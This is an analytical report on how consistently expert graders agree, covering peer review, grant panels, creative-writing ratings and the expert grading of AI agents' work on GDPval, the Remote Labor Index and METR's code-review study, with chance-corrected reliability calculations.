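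The estimate of zero comes from only 26 people, so it could be far off. Still, in all four cases, roughly 40% or more of the disagreement about an application came from reviewers' inconsistency with themselves. Even two reviewers with the same tastes and severity would have given different scores fairly often. People do agree with themselves more than with others, as Viswesvaran and colleagues found in every comparison they made of job ratings.

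### When only the good work is left

The most pessimistic result about expert judgement comes from a replica of the NIH's grant review process. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, collected 43 reviewers' scores and written critiques of 25 real applications and found no agreement about the applications' quality. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.084 for individual reviewers in a talk on the project, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*. Pier and colleagues concluded that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

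However, all 25 applications were good enough to eventually win funding, and a narrow range of quality lowers reliability coefficients. This may also have happened with the surgeons who graded chatbot answers. Suppose the variance between applications, D, is 1 and the noise, E, is 2 for all the applications a funder receives, so one reviewer's reliability is 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33. If quality follows a bell curve and we keep only the best fifth, D shrinks to about 0.22. The noise is still 2, so reliability drops to 0.22 / 2.22 = 0.10, even though the reviewers' errors are no larger.

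That calculation assumes that the selected applications were truly the best fifth. If three reviewers of the same reliability had chosen them by average score, the selection would have included some weaker applications, D would be about 0.53, and reliability would be 0.21. Preselection could therefore explain much of the low agreement that Pier and colleagues found, but perhaps not all of it.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, tested the same idea on 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 across the full set. When they kept only the highest-ranked applications, the estimates were low, and several were exactly zero. This probably exaggerates the problem, because they selected applications using the same scores that they then analysed. That narrows the differences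 between applications' average scores, including differences due to luck, but doesn't reduce the disagreement among each application's three reviewers. Pier and colleagues avoided this bias by collecting new scores.

When a study measures how close reviewers' scores are, a narrow range can also make the reviewers look more reliable than they are. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the closest scores, on average 0.54 points from an application's mean, but also the lowest ICC, at 0.18. Reviewers at the Kavli Trust were one point away on average, yet the ICC was higher, at 0.26. Dam's scores simply varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.84 against Kavli's 1.64. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which used the same kind of distance measure, reports very high agreement among the reviewers of a European research programme and suggests that this may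 be partly because the proposals were of high quality. Such agreement doesn't show that the reviewers could have ranked the proposals.

NeurIPS committees also disagreed about which papers were best. In 2021, two committees each chose a few of the same 882 papers to highlight with talks. One chose 29 and the other 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced an overlap of about one.

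A narrow range does not explain every low coefficient. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* found that a narrow range lowered the reliability of ratings collected for research by about 13% when supervisors answered several questions, and by about 2% when they answered one. It had no detectable effect on the reliability of ratings that employers collected for their own decisions.

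### Training, errors and time

Shared professional training does not seem to be enough to make reviewers agree. Every reviewer in these studies was qualified, and in the Norwegian data the specialists whom funders picked for a particular application disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers. Specialists may notice more things to disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest cases.

Training reviewers to use a scale is more promising. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) tested a short training video on 75 public health professors. Those who watched it scored more consistently, whether or not they had reviewed before. But they were scoring brief descriptions, which is easier than scoring full applications. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence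 that any method works.

Discussion may not have the same effect as training, because it can produce agreement within a panel but not between panels. Carnes and Pier's reviewers met in four panels. After discussion, agreement (alpha) rose to 0.665 within panels but was −0.052 between them. Each panel had settled on its own standard, so an applicant's score still depended on which panel read the application.

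It is unclear whether reviewers agree more about work with obvious faults. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the best. Most of that gap could be chance agreement, which is higher for rejections when reviewers think few applications deserve funding. The same reviewers' scores differed more on the poorer applications.

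Schmaling and Gallo's experiment is a better test, because the summaries spelled out the weaknesses and every reviewer read them. It shows that reviewers can see the same fault and still disagree about how much it matters. For the application with no weaknesses, 55% of reviewers gave the most common overall score, compared with 29% for the application with two. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), Pier's team similarly found that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned weaknesses into a score, but no two did it in quite the same way.

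Other faults are hard to notice. *Structured peer review* describes a pilot at 23 journals in which reviewers of 107 manuscripts agreed 72% of the time about whether the text was well organised, but only 52% of the time about the statistics and 53% about whether the data supported the conclusions. At NeurIPS, some decisions were split because one committee found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other missed.

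More time may make reviewers more consistent, but the measured benefit is small. Norwegian reviewers who had to study an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Some graders have had far less time. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) describes 145 readers marking essays by about 80,000 candidates in a week. The reported score was the sum of two readings, so each reader averaged about 1,100 readings, or about two minutes per reading if they worked forty hours.

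### The reliability of one professional judgement

The table puts the studies on a common scale as far as possible. Coefficients of different types are only roughly comparable.

| Work judged | Source | Reliability of one rater | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts and abstracts | Bornmann and colleagues | 0.23–0.34 | Publication |
| Conference papers, 2014 | Cortes and Lawrence | at most 0.29 (calculated) | Publication |
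| Conference papers, 2021 | Beygelzimer and colleagues | at most 0.31 (calculated) | Publication |
| Norwegian grant applications | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.18–0.29 | Funding |
| Biomedical grant applications | Erosheva and colleagues | 0.37 | Funding |
| NIH applications that had won funding | Carnes and Pier | 0.08 | Nothing (a replica) |
| Student papers | Diederich and colleagues | below 0.5 | Nothing (a study) |
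| Job performance | Viswesvaran and colleagues | 0.52 | Pay and promotion |

Excluding the preselected NIH applications, one professional without special training in the scale usually reaches a reliability of about 0.2 to 0.4. The ten poets who rated science-fiction poems were typical, at 0.33 each. Supervisors do better, but no setting here has single-rater scores that are close to dependable.

Some researchers think reviewers agree more than these results suggest. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found that a German journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection, and recommends coefficients such as Gwet's in place of Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa. The kappa paradox, in which kappa is low even though raters usually agree, may account for some of the low kappas. But it can't explain the low ICCs, or why half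 of the papers on a NeurIPS programme would change if the submissions were reviewed again.

Conference reviewing is the closest of these settings to the Remote Labor Index, because in both about three experts judge each piece of work against an absolute standard. But a NeurIPS reviewer judges whether a paper is original and important, while someone grading a floor plan can compare it with a client's brief and a professional's version. That should make agreement easier, at least about whether the agent did what the client asked. Graders on the Remote Labor Index also vote independently, so their agreement can't come from settling on a common standard in discussion.

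The range of quality has probably made a larger difference so far. When agents failed nearly every project, much of their work was so poor that experts had little to disagree about, whereas the papers that split the NeurIPS committees were often borderline. As agents get closer to the professional standard, more of their work will be borderline too, and graders will disagree more often about whether it passes, even if they are just as skilled and careful.

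## How reliable has the expert grading of agent work been so far?

Two large projects published figures in October 2025 on how often their raters agree about AI work. Agreement was 70.8% on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and 94.4% on the Remote Labor Index. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the projects measured agreement differently and because agents did so badly on the Remote Labor Index that raters failed nearly all their work, which made agreement by chance more likely. After a correction for chance, GDPval's raters are about as consistent as the Remote Labor Index's, and possibly more so.

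### Blind comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, turn real work of their own into tasks for AI models. Expert raters graded 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, which take a professional about seven hours each. In one example, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a printable guide to the club's reservation procedure, using a list of steps and a file of screenshots (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026, conference poster).

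Raters who work in the relevant occupation read the request and the supplied files, rank two or more deliverables without being told who made them, and explain their rankings in writing. Each model attempted each task three times, and three raters compared each attempt with the professional's version, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work.

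The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some raters may have guessed which deliverable came from a machine.

To measure agreement, they gave each verdict a score H, which is 1 if the rater prefers the model's work, 0 if the rater prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two raters of the same deliverable,

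agreement = 1 − |H1 − H2|

Two experts who both prefer the model's reservation guide score 1. If one prefers it and the other calls a tie, they score 0.5, and if they prefer different guides, they score 0. Averaged over pairs of raters, deliverables and models, the result was 70.8%. (This leaves out 12 tasks that OpenAI's AI grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, could not handle reliably.)

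Because of the half credit, the share of pairs who gave the same verdict could be lower than 70.8%. Suppose that 10% of verdicts were ties. If two raters never called a tie on the same deliverable, 20% of pairs would include one tie. Half credit for those pairs would account for 10 of the missing 29.2 points, and pairs who contradicted each other would account for the other 19.2. If raters always agreed about ties, contradictions would account for all 29.2 points. Under this assumption, then, about 19% to 29% of pairs had one expert who thought the model had done better and another who thought the professional had.

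A second experiment in the paper fits this estimate. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the occupation how bad GPT-5's deliverables were when they had lost to the professional's. The most common answer was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and about 29% of answers called it bad or catastrophic. In 23% of answers, the new expert disagreed with the original rater and thought GPT-5's version was better. This is only a loose check, because the new experts could not call a tie and presumably knew the first verdict.

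Harshness can't explain much of this disagreement, because even a severe rater on GDPval has to say which deliverable is better, whereas one on the Remote Labor Index can fail everything. The experts must have noticed different things, valued them differently or judged inconsistently. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on calculations and on following instructions. A rater who cares most about presentation and one who checks the calculations first could easily choose different winners.

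### Correcting GDPval's figure for chance

The 70.8% includes agreement that would arise by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues write that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable to their data because the scores are ordered. This is a fair objection to the unweighted kappas, which treat a win against a tie as just as large a disagreement as a win against a loss. It doesn't apply to alpha or weighted kappa, which can both count some disagreements as smaller than others. Their agreement formula, 1 − |H1 − H2|, is the same as the observed agreement in a weighted kappa that gives half credit for verdicts one step apart, but it lacks kappa's correction for chance.

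The term is easy to estimate from the win rates. Suppose a model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50%, which is roughly how GPT-5 did. Two raters who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would contradict each other in 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% of cases. In another 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, exactly one of them would call a tie, for half credit. Their average disagreement would be 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 51%, and

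κ = (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.40

The table repeats the calculation for other mixes of verdicts, always with 70.8% agreement.

| Wins | Ties | Losses | Agreement expected by chance | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 55% | 50.5% | 0.41 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 51.0% | 0.40 |
| 35% | 20% | 45% | 52.5% | 0.39 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 55.0% | 0.35 |
| 64% | 10% | 26% | 57.7% | 0.31 |

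The number of ties has little effect on the result. The one-sidedness of the verdicts has a larger effect, which is a problem because the 70.8% is an average over models of very different strength. GPT-4o, for example, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Raters agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's, but chance agreement is also highest for them. A proper correction would estimate chance agreement for each model separately.

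The last row is for a model that wins or ties 74% of the time, as the best model did by the time of the 2026 poster. Chance agreement is close to its minimum of about 50% when models are near parity with professionals, and it rises again once models usually win. A later agreement figure of 70.8% would therefore be slightly weaker evidence of consistency than the original figure.

The agreement of about 0.4 among GDPval's raters is at the top of the 0.2 to 0.4 range typical of a single professional reviewer, and slightly above the kappa of 0.34 between whole NeurIPS committees, although different coefficients are only roughly comparable. This relatively high agreement seems plausible because GDPval's raters had two finished pieces of work side by side, a specific request to check them against, and more than an hour to do it.

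### Quick verdicts in the Remote Labor Index

On the Remote Labor Index, raters know which deliverable is the agent's, and they decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement after finding that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards. Raters learned from training videos and documents to look for common failings of AI work, such as nonsensical text in images, and to forgive an agent's minor flaws if the professional's version had similar ones.

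| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Professionals in the occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Average time the professional needed | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Average time per comparison | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Does the rater know which work is AI's? | No, except from its style | Yes |
| Verdict | Which deliverable is better | Whether a client would accept the agent's |
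| Reported agreement | 70.8%, with half credit for some ties | 94.4% |

Eleven minutes was usually enough to grade a project in 2025, even one that had taken a freelancer several days. More than a third of the deliverables were incomplete, and about 18% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some videos were far too short, for example eight seconds long when the client wanted eight minutes. Raters had instructions to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

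The 94.4% agreement also reflects how Mazeika and colleagues prepared the raters. They kept revising the instructions and checking the raters' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects, and the 94.4% came from the final instructions. Raw agreement is a risky target when nearly all the work fails, because making raters harsher will raise it even if they get no better at recognising good work.

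### Correcting the index's figure for chance

We can use the published scores to narrow down how often individual raters passed the work, and therefore the kappa that corresponds to the 94.4% figure. This requires assuming that 94.4% is the share of rater pairs who gave the same pass-or-fail verdict, and that a majority of raters passed 1.75% of the work, the average score of the six agents in the paper's main results.

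When three raters split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. If 5.6% of pairs disagreed, the raters split on 5.6% × 3/2 = 8.4% of projects, or about 20 of an agent's 240. A typical agent passed only about 4 projects, so split votes outnumbered passes by almost five to one.

The scores do not reveal whether the passes were unanimous, so the table shows both extremes. The project counts are for a typical agent.

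| | Every pass unanimous | Every pass by two votes to one |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with three votes to pass | 4 | 0 |
| Projects with two | 0 | 4 |
| Projects with one | 20 | 16 |
| Projects with none | 216 | 220 |
| Share of passes among all ratings | 4.55% | 3.38% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Kappa is therefore between about 0.14 and 0.36, which overlaps with the results for peer review and is lower than the estimate for GDPval. If one rater passed an agent's deliverable, a second rater would pass it only 17% to 38% of the time. The raters agreed much more reliably that work was bad than on which few deliverables were acceptable.

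Both assumptions could be wrong. Scale Labs says the 94.4% was "achieved using a majority vote from three independent evaluators", which might mean that all three raters agreed on 94.4% of the projects. Kappa would then be between 0.22 and 0.46. Mazeika and colleagues also checked every pass themselves to catch work that raters had wrongly accepted. If they overturned some passes before publishing the scores, raters had originally passed more than 1.75%, and kappa would also be higher.

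To check whether raters had failed acceptable work, two of the researchers regraded one deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no such errors. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%, because a rate that high would still produce no errors in a sample of 50 about one time in twenty. But 5.8% is more than twice the best agent's score of 2.5%. The audit is good evidence that raters rarely failed acceptable work, but it can't rule out that they failed more acceptable deliverables than they passed.

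### Comparing one agent with another

Pass rates near zero make it hard to tell which agent is better, so Mazeika and colleagues also had raters compare two agents' deliverables for the same project. Raters judged which one was closer to something a client would accept and which was of higher quality. The researchers combined these answers into a single verdict favouring one agent or neither, and used quality only when both agents had completed the project. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average.

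Two raters gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and contradicted each other 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one rater preferred an agent and the other had no preference, assuming that both published percentages refer to pairs of raters. GDPval's measure gives half credit for such cases, so agreement on that measure would be 0.569 + 0.372/2 = 75.5%. Chance agreement would be 55.6% if the three verdicts were equally common and 62.5% if half of them favoured neither agent. Chance-corrected agreement would then be 0.45 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, compared with 0.40 for GDPval.

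So the headline figures of 94.4% and 70.8% exaggerate the difference between the two projects. The two sets of raters seem about equally consistent when they have to say which of two deliverables is better, even though GDPval's raters spent more than three times as long. The comparisons on the Remote Labor Index may have been easier, because two agents can fail in obviously different ways. For example, one might submit a rough but complete animation and the other a file that doesn't open.

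Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the 5.9% that raters nearly always agree on which agent did better. This slightly overstates agreement, because a rater without a preference can't contradict anyone. When both raters had a preference, they chose the same agent at most 56.9 / (56.9 + 5.9) = 91% of the time. The true share is lower if some of the shared verdicts were ties, but it is probably still higher than on GDPval, where the same calculation with 10% ties gives 68% to 76%.

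### What happens to agreement as scores rise

Agents have improved quickly since these measurements. By early 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. In November, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, and the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

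Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and larger budgets than in 2025. They also worked in pairs, with one agent inspecting the other's deliverable as a demanding client would and sending it back for changes. This probably makes the raters' job harder, because an agent that opens files and takes screenshots will catch many of the empty files and truncated videos that raters used to reject within minutes, leaving raters with the flaws it missed.

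In one of the July projects, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new cut of stone, along with realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's ring far better than earlier agents' attempts, but still unprofessional on closer examination because the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. A rater has to know something about jewellery to fail a ring for that reason, whereas anyone can see that a file is empty.

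Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement among raters to fall, and suggested countering this with more experienced raters and more time. But the scoreboard still lists the 94.4% agreement they measured when the record score was 2.5%, alongside scores more than six times as high. Neither the Center for AI Safety's July update nor Anthropic's table of scores gives a newer agreement figure.

Raw agreement is likely to fall somewhat even if the raters are as discerning as ever, because raters agree by chance less often when results are mixed. The table shows the agreement to expect if kappa stayed within the range calculated for 2025, assuming that individual raters pass work as often as the majority does.

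| Agent | Score | Expected agreement if kappa is 0.14 | Expected agreement if kappa is 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 93% | 95% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 77% | 83% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 71% | 79% |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 58% | 69% |

These figures are not forecasts, because kappa tends to change with the pass rate. Still, for the 94.4% agreement rate to hold at a score of 41.3%, kappa would have to be 0.88, far higher than any value reported for a single professional judgement in peer review or creative work. If raters on the index are about as consistent as those on GDPval, two of them would now disagree on roughly 30% of Fable 5.2's projects.

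Checking the raters is also harder now, because a score of 41.3% means 99 passes to review. A score of 2.5% meant only six, so the researchers could look at each one. But 99 passes are enough to show whether raters agree on which work is good, whereas four per agent were too few.

Each project is worth only 0.4 percentage points, but a few can noticeably change a score. US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5, and its first published score of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If the agent had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Its later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes, three more than in the first count. If three split votes had gone the other way, the score would have changed by as much as it did with those three extra passes.

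### A second opinion on accepted code

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, raters compare an agent's work with a professional's but don't judge whether the professional's own work would pass. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether it would for software in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that grades agents' fixes with automated tests. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would accept the agents' fixes.

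Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 fixes by AI models and 47 by human programmers. The projects had already accepted, or "merged", all 47 human fixes. METR told the maintainers that some of the fixes came from people, but not which ones. The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human fixes (68%).

Work that was accepted once often fails a second review. The fixes were small, averaging about 17 changed lines. METR used the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes on second review as a benchmark and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. Even after that adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

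The result can be set beside other cases in which a second judge looked at work that a first judge had already decided on.

| First decision | Share upheld by a second judge | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| An expert on GDPval preferred the professional's work to GPT-5's | 77% | 61% |
| An open-source project merged a programmer's fix | 68% | Unknown |
| A NeurIPS committee accepted a paper in 2021 | 49% | 23% |
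| A rater on the Remote Labor Index passed an agent's work in 2025 | 17–38% (calculated) | 3–5% |

The shares in the middle column aren't directly comparable, because a second judge who accepts most things will uphold most acceptances. For GDPval, a randomly chosen expert would have declined to call GPT-5's version better 61% of the time, so 77% is a smaller improvement on chance than it looks. The code result can't be corrected for this because all 47 fixes had the same first verdict, so we can't tell whether the maintainers distinguish merged fixes from rejected human fixes.

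METR's study also can't show how often two maintainers agree, because no two of them reviewed the same fix. Scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study, but METR divided the fixes between them at random. A maintainer may have rejected a fix because they disagreed with whoever merged it, because the project's standards had changed since the merge, or because they happened to judge it differently that day. With 47 fixes, the estimate is also imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%.

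Several features of the study make it unclear whether 68% is too high or too low. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, although they knew the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. They might have recognised some of the old fixes, which would make acceptance more likely. METR also asked them to ignore a fix's lack of proper tests of its own, which is a reason for rejection in ordinary reviews. But they could earn a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly, which may have encouraged them to look for faults.

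The maintainers also estimated how close each fix was to being ready to merge, and their answers suggest that many of the rejected fixes were almost ready. The human fixes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. Two maintainers could agree that a fix was nearly finished but give opposite verdicts, because one would merge it as it was and the other would ask for another change.

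Work that is further from finished is easier to judge. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI models do tasks from their own research organisation, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. The best models met 65% of the criteria the organisation would use to judge an employee's work, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Their verdict would have been the same if a second rater had scored the work at 55% or 75%. But for a code change scored at 90%, a ten-point difference can decide whether it is merged.

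## Who should do the grading?

To grade AI agents' work, researchers have used professionals from the relevant occupation, general workers trained to grade, and people who had already completed the same task. The choice affects how closely the graders agree, how much the grading costs and what the grades measure. Experts are scarce and expensive, so it helps to know first how much worse the grades are without them.

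### Experts and novices

Kaufman and colleagues had ten poets and 106 college students rate the same 205 science-fiction poems, and found a correlation of only 0.22 between the two groups' average ratings. The students also rated the poems much higher, averaging 4.5 out of 6 against the poets' 3.1. Both groups were asked to spread the poems roughly evenly over the six levels, which would have produced an average of 3.5.

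In 2009, Kaufman and colleagues made the same comparison with 203 short stories by the students who had written the poems. The experts were ten published writers, most with postgraduate degrees in creative writing or English. This time the novices' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.71 and were only slightly more generous. The novices seem to have been the same 106 people, since the two groups match in age and sex, so the difference in results probably comes from the type of writing. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that novices agree with experts more about stories because far more people read fiction than poetry.

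A low correlation can mean that two panels value different things or that their average ratings are noisy. To estimate the correlation without the noise, we can divide it by the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities. This gives 0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935) = 0.24 for poems and 0.709 / √(0.924 × 0.925) = 0.77 for stories. Noise therefore explains almost none of the disagreement about poems, and students would still have preferred different poems from the poets no matter how many more of them had given ratings.

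The same method shows how well various raters would match the consensus of a very large panel of experts.

| Raters | Correlation with expert consensus, poems | Correlation with expert consensus, stories |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 106 students | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited students | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| One expert | 0.58 | 0.74 |

For stories, 106 students are about as good as one expert. For poems, one poet is much better than any number of students.

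Expert opinion is the standard in the table, but researchers don't always want to know what experts think. Kaufman and colleagues compare the Academy Awards, which rely on experts, with the People's Choice Awards, which rely on the public. A studio that wants to predict ticket sales might learn more from the public.

### People with some expertise

*Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviews how closely teachers, keen amateurs and other "quasi-experts" match experts. The table gives some of its results and one from the poetry study, for art teachers.

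| Work | Raters | Experts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 poems | Gifted high-school students | Writers, teachers and psychologists | 0.78 |
| 27 short stories | Gifted high-school students | Writers, teachers and psychologists | 0.77 |
| Films | Users of film websites | Professional critics | 0.72 |
| Films | College students | Professional critics | 0.43 |
| 22 collages by children | Art teachers | Artists | 0.65 |
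| 22 collages by children | Psychologists | Artists | 0.44 |

The gifted students matched the experts about as well as some types of expert matched each other. Correlations between the writers, teachers and psychologists ranged from 0.67 to 0.90.

Kaufman and colleagues cite a guideline that novices' ratings should correlate with experts' at about 0.90 before novices replace experts in scoring individuals, though a lower correlation is enough for comparing groups. No group in the table reaches 0.90. For comparing averages over many works, people with some expertise seem good enough to grade student fiction, student poetry and films. In art, it depends on what they know, though 22 collages are too few to be sure. In music, schoolteachers agreed with music theorists about children's compositions, but other children's ratings were unrelated to either group's.

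None of these studies covers work like contracts or mechanical drawings. Kaufman and Baer expect novices to do worse in fields where experts largely agree on what good work requires, such as the hard sciences, because novices lack knowledge that nearly every expert has. Amateurs can still do well at technical tasks that mostly involve looking. When NASA asked amateur astronomers to mark craters in photographs of Mars, their average coordinates matched the experts' findings.

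Spotting empty files and truncated videos, as raters on the Remote Labor Index often did in 2025, doesn't require an expert. A benchmark could save money by having general workers reject the obvious failures and send everything else to experts, though the savings will shrink as agents improve.

### Matching raters to the work

An expert can still be the wrong rater. Kaufman and Baer doubt that a panel fit to award the Pulitzer Prize would be ideal for judging poems by fourth-graders, and they point out that an expert on haiku may not be the best judge of sonnets.

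GDPval's raters work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. This is a fairly close match, but occupations are broad, and a lawyer who negotiates technology licences may know little about divorce. The raters may also have less experience than the task creators. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the task creators averaged 14 years in the profession, but they recruited additional experts for the grading, and the average doesn't cover them.

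For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues give one agreement figure for trained workers and subject experts together. It would be more useful to know whether the subject experts rejected work that the trained workers passed. Benchmark designers could find out by having both groups grade the same sample of deliverables, ideally ones close to the pass mark.

Raters on the index view everything in a web-based tool that displays dozens of file formats, so they don't need the professional's software or the skill to use it. But the tool only partly supports complex layer effects in Photoshop files. A designer who opened such a file in Photoshop might find a fault that a rater using the tool would miss.

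The index asks whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Most clients are not experts in what they buy, so they may accept a floor plan and learn that a wall is in the wrong place only when the builder arrives. A subject expert can anticipate what the client would think after using the work. But experts may also reject work over details that no client would care about, which is presumably why Mazeika and colleagues tell raters to take the client's point of view.

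### Graders who have already solved the problem

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, matched raters to tasks even more closely. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS and not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors to run experiments and write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

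The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models with the best scores on the Remote Labor Index. One of their papers, on the personas of language models, received 2 out of 6, a "Reject". The other, on detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built to handle, received 1, a "Strong Reject".

Ordinary conference reviewers often come from a neighbouring field and spend a few hours on a paper. The authors had worked on the same questions for months, so they could follow the agent's reasoning in detail. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, noticed that the agent concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. Both graders also saw that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, which an outsider could not have known.

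This closeness to the problem could also bias the graders. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and might prefer their own approach to the agent's. The graders were also coauthors of the evaluation, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. The study reports only one set of scores for each paper, so we can't tell whether another specialist would have agreed.

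Bias probably did not decide these two cases. The conference would have rejected both papers without review because they exceeded its nine-page limit, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections. For a paper near the borderline, however, an author's attachment to one method could easily change the verdict. Adding a second grader, a specialist with no stake in the original paper, would guard against this.

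A reference deliverable gives raters who haven't done a task some of the knowledge they would have gained by doing it. For example, a Remote Labor Index rater judging a bathroom redesign can see how a professional did it. That professional would know the problem better than the rater, but would recognise their own work, so a benchmark that hides which version is human can't use them to grade it.

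### Experts from different schools

Well-qualified experts may disagree because their profession has no single standard for good work. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together, then independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

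The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on which quality was being rated. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability to only 0.22 to 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more about suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could be fatal, than about ADHD.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Expert B wanted replies warm and practical enough that the user would then seek help. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI can't see.

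The lowest ICC was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

On boundaries, raters A and C mainly had different standards for an acceptable reply. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, and Jafari and colleagues infer that when one rater scored a reply high, others systematically scored it low. But differences in severity alone can make alpha negative. If three raters gave every reply a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively, alpha would be −0.5 (measuring distance by squared differences), though none of them would have ranked any reply above another. C's grades barely varied,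 so they can't have fallen much when A's rose.

The evidence that outlook caused the disagreement is weak. There was only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so we can't tell whether the grades reflect the outlook or the individual's habits. People interviewed after grading may also overstate how much a philosophy guided their grades. The article is also inconsistent about the two scales for potential harm. It first describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats C's high scores on these two as a sign that C saw more harm. If 5 was the best score, C considered the replies safer than the other psychiatrists did, and so was not stricter on every scale.

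A researcher could raise the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between graders, by hiring three psychiatrists from the same school of thought, but this wouldn't make the grades more valid. Suppose the variance in grades has three equal, independent parts: the quality that all schools recognise, the tastes of the grader's school, and individual noise. The ICC for a single grade would be 2/3 if the psychiatrists all came from one school, because they would share its tastes, and 1/3 if they each came from a different school.

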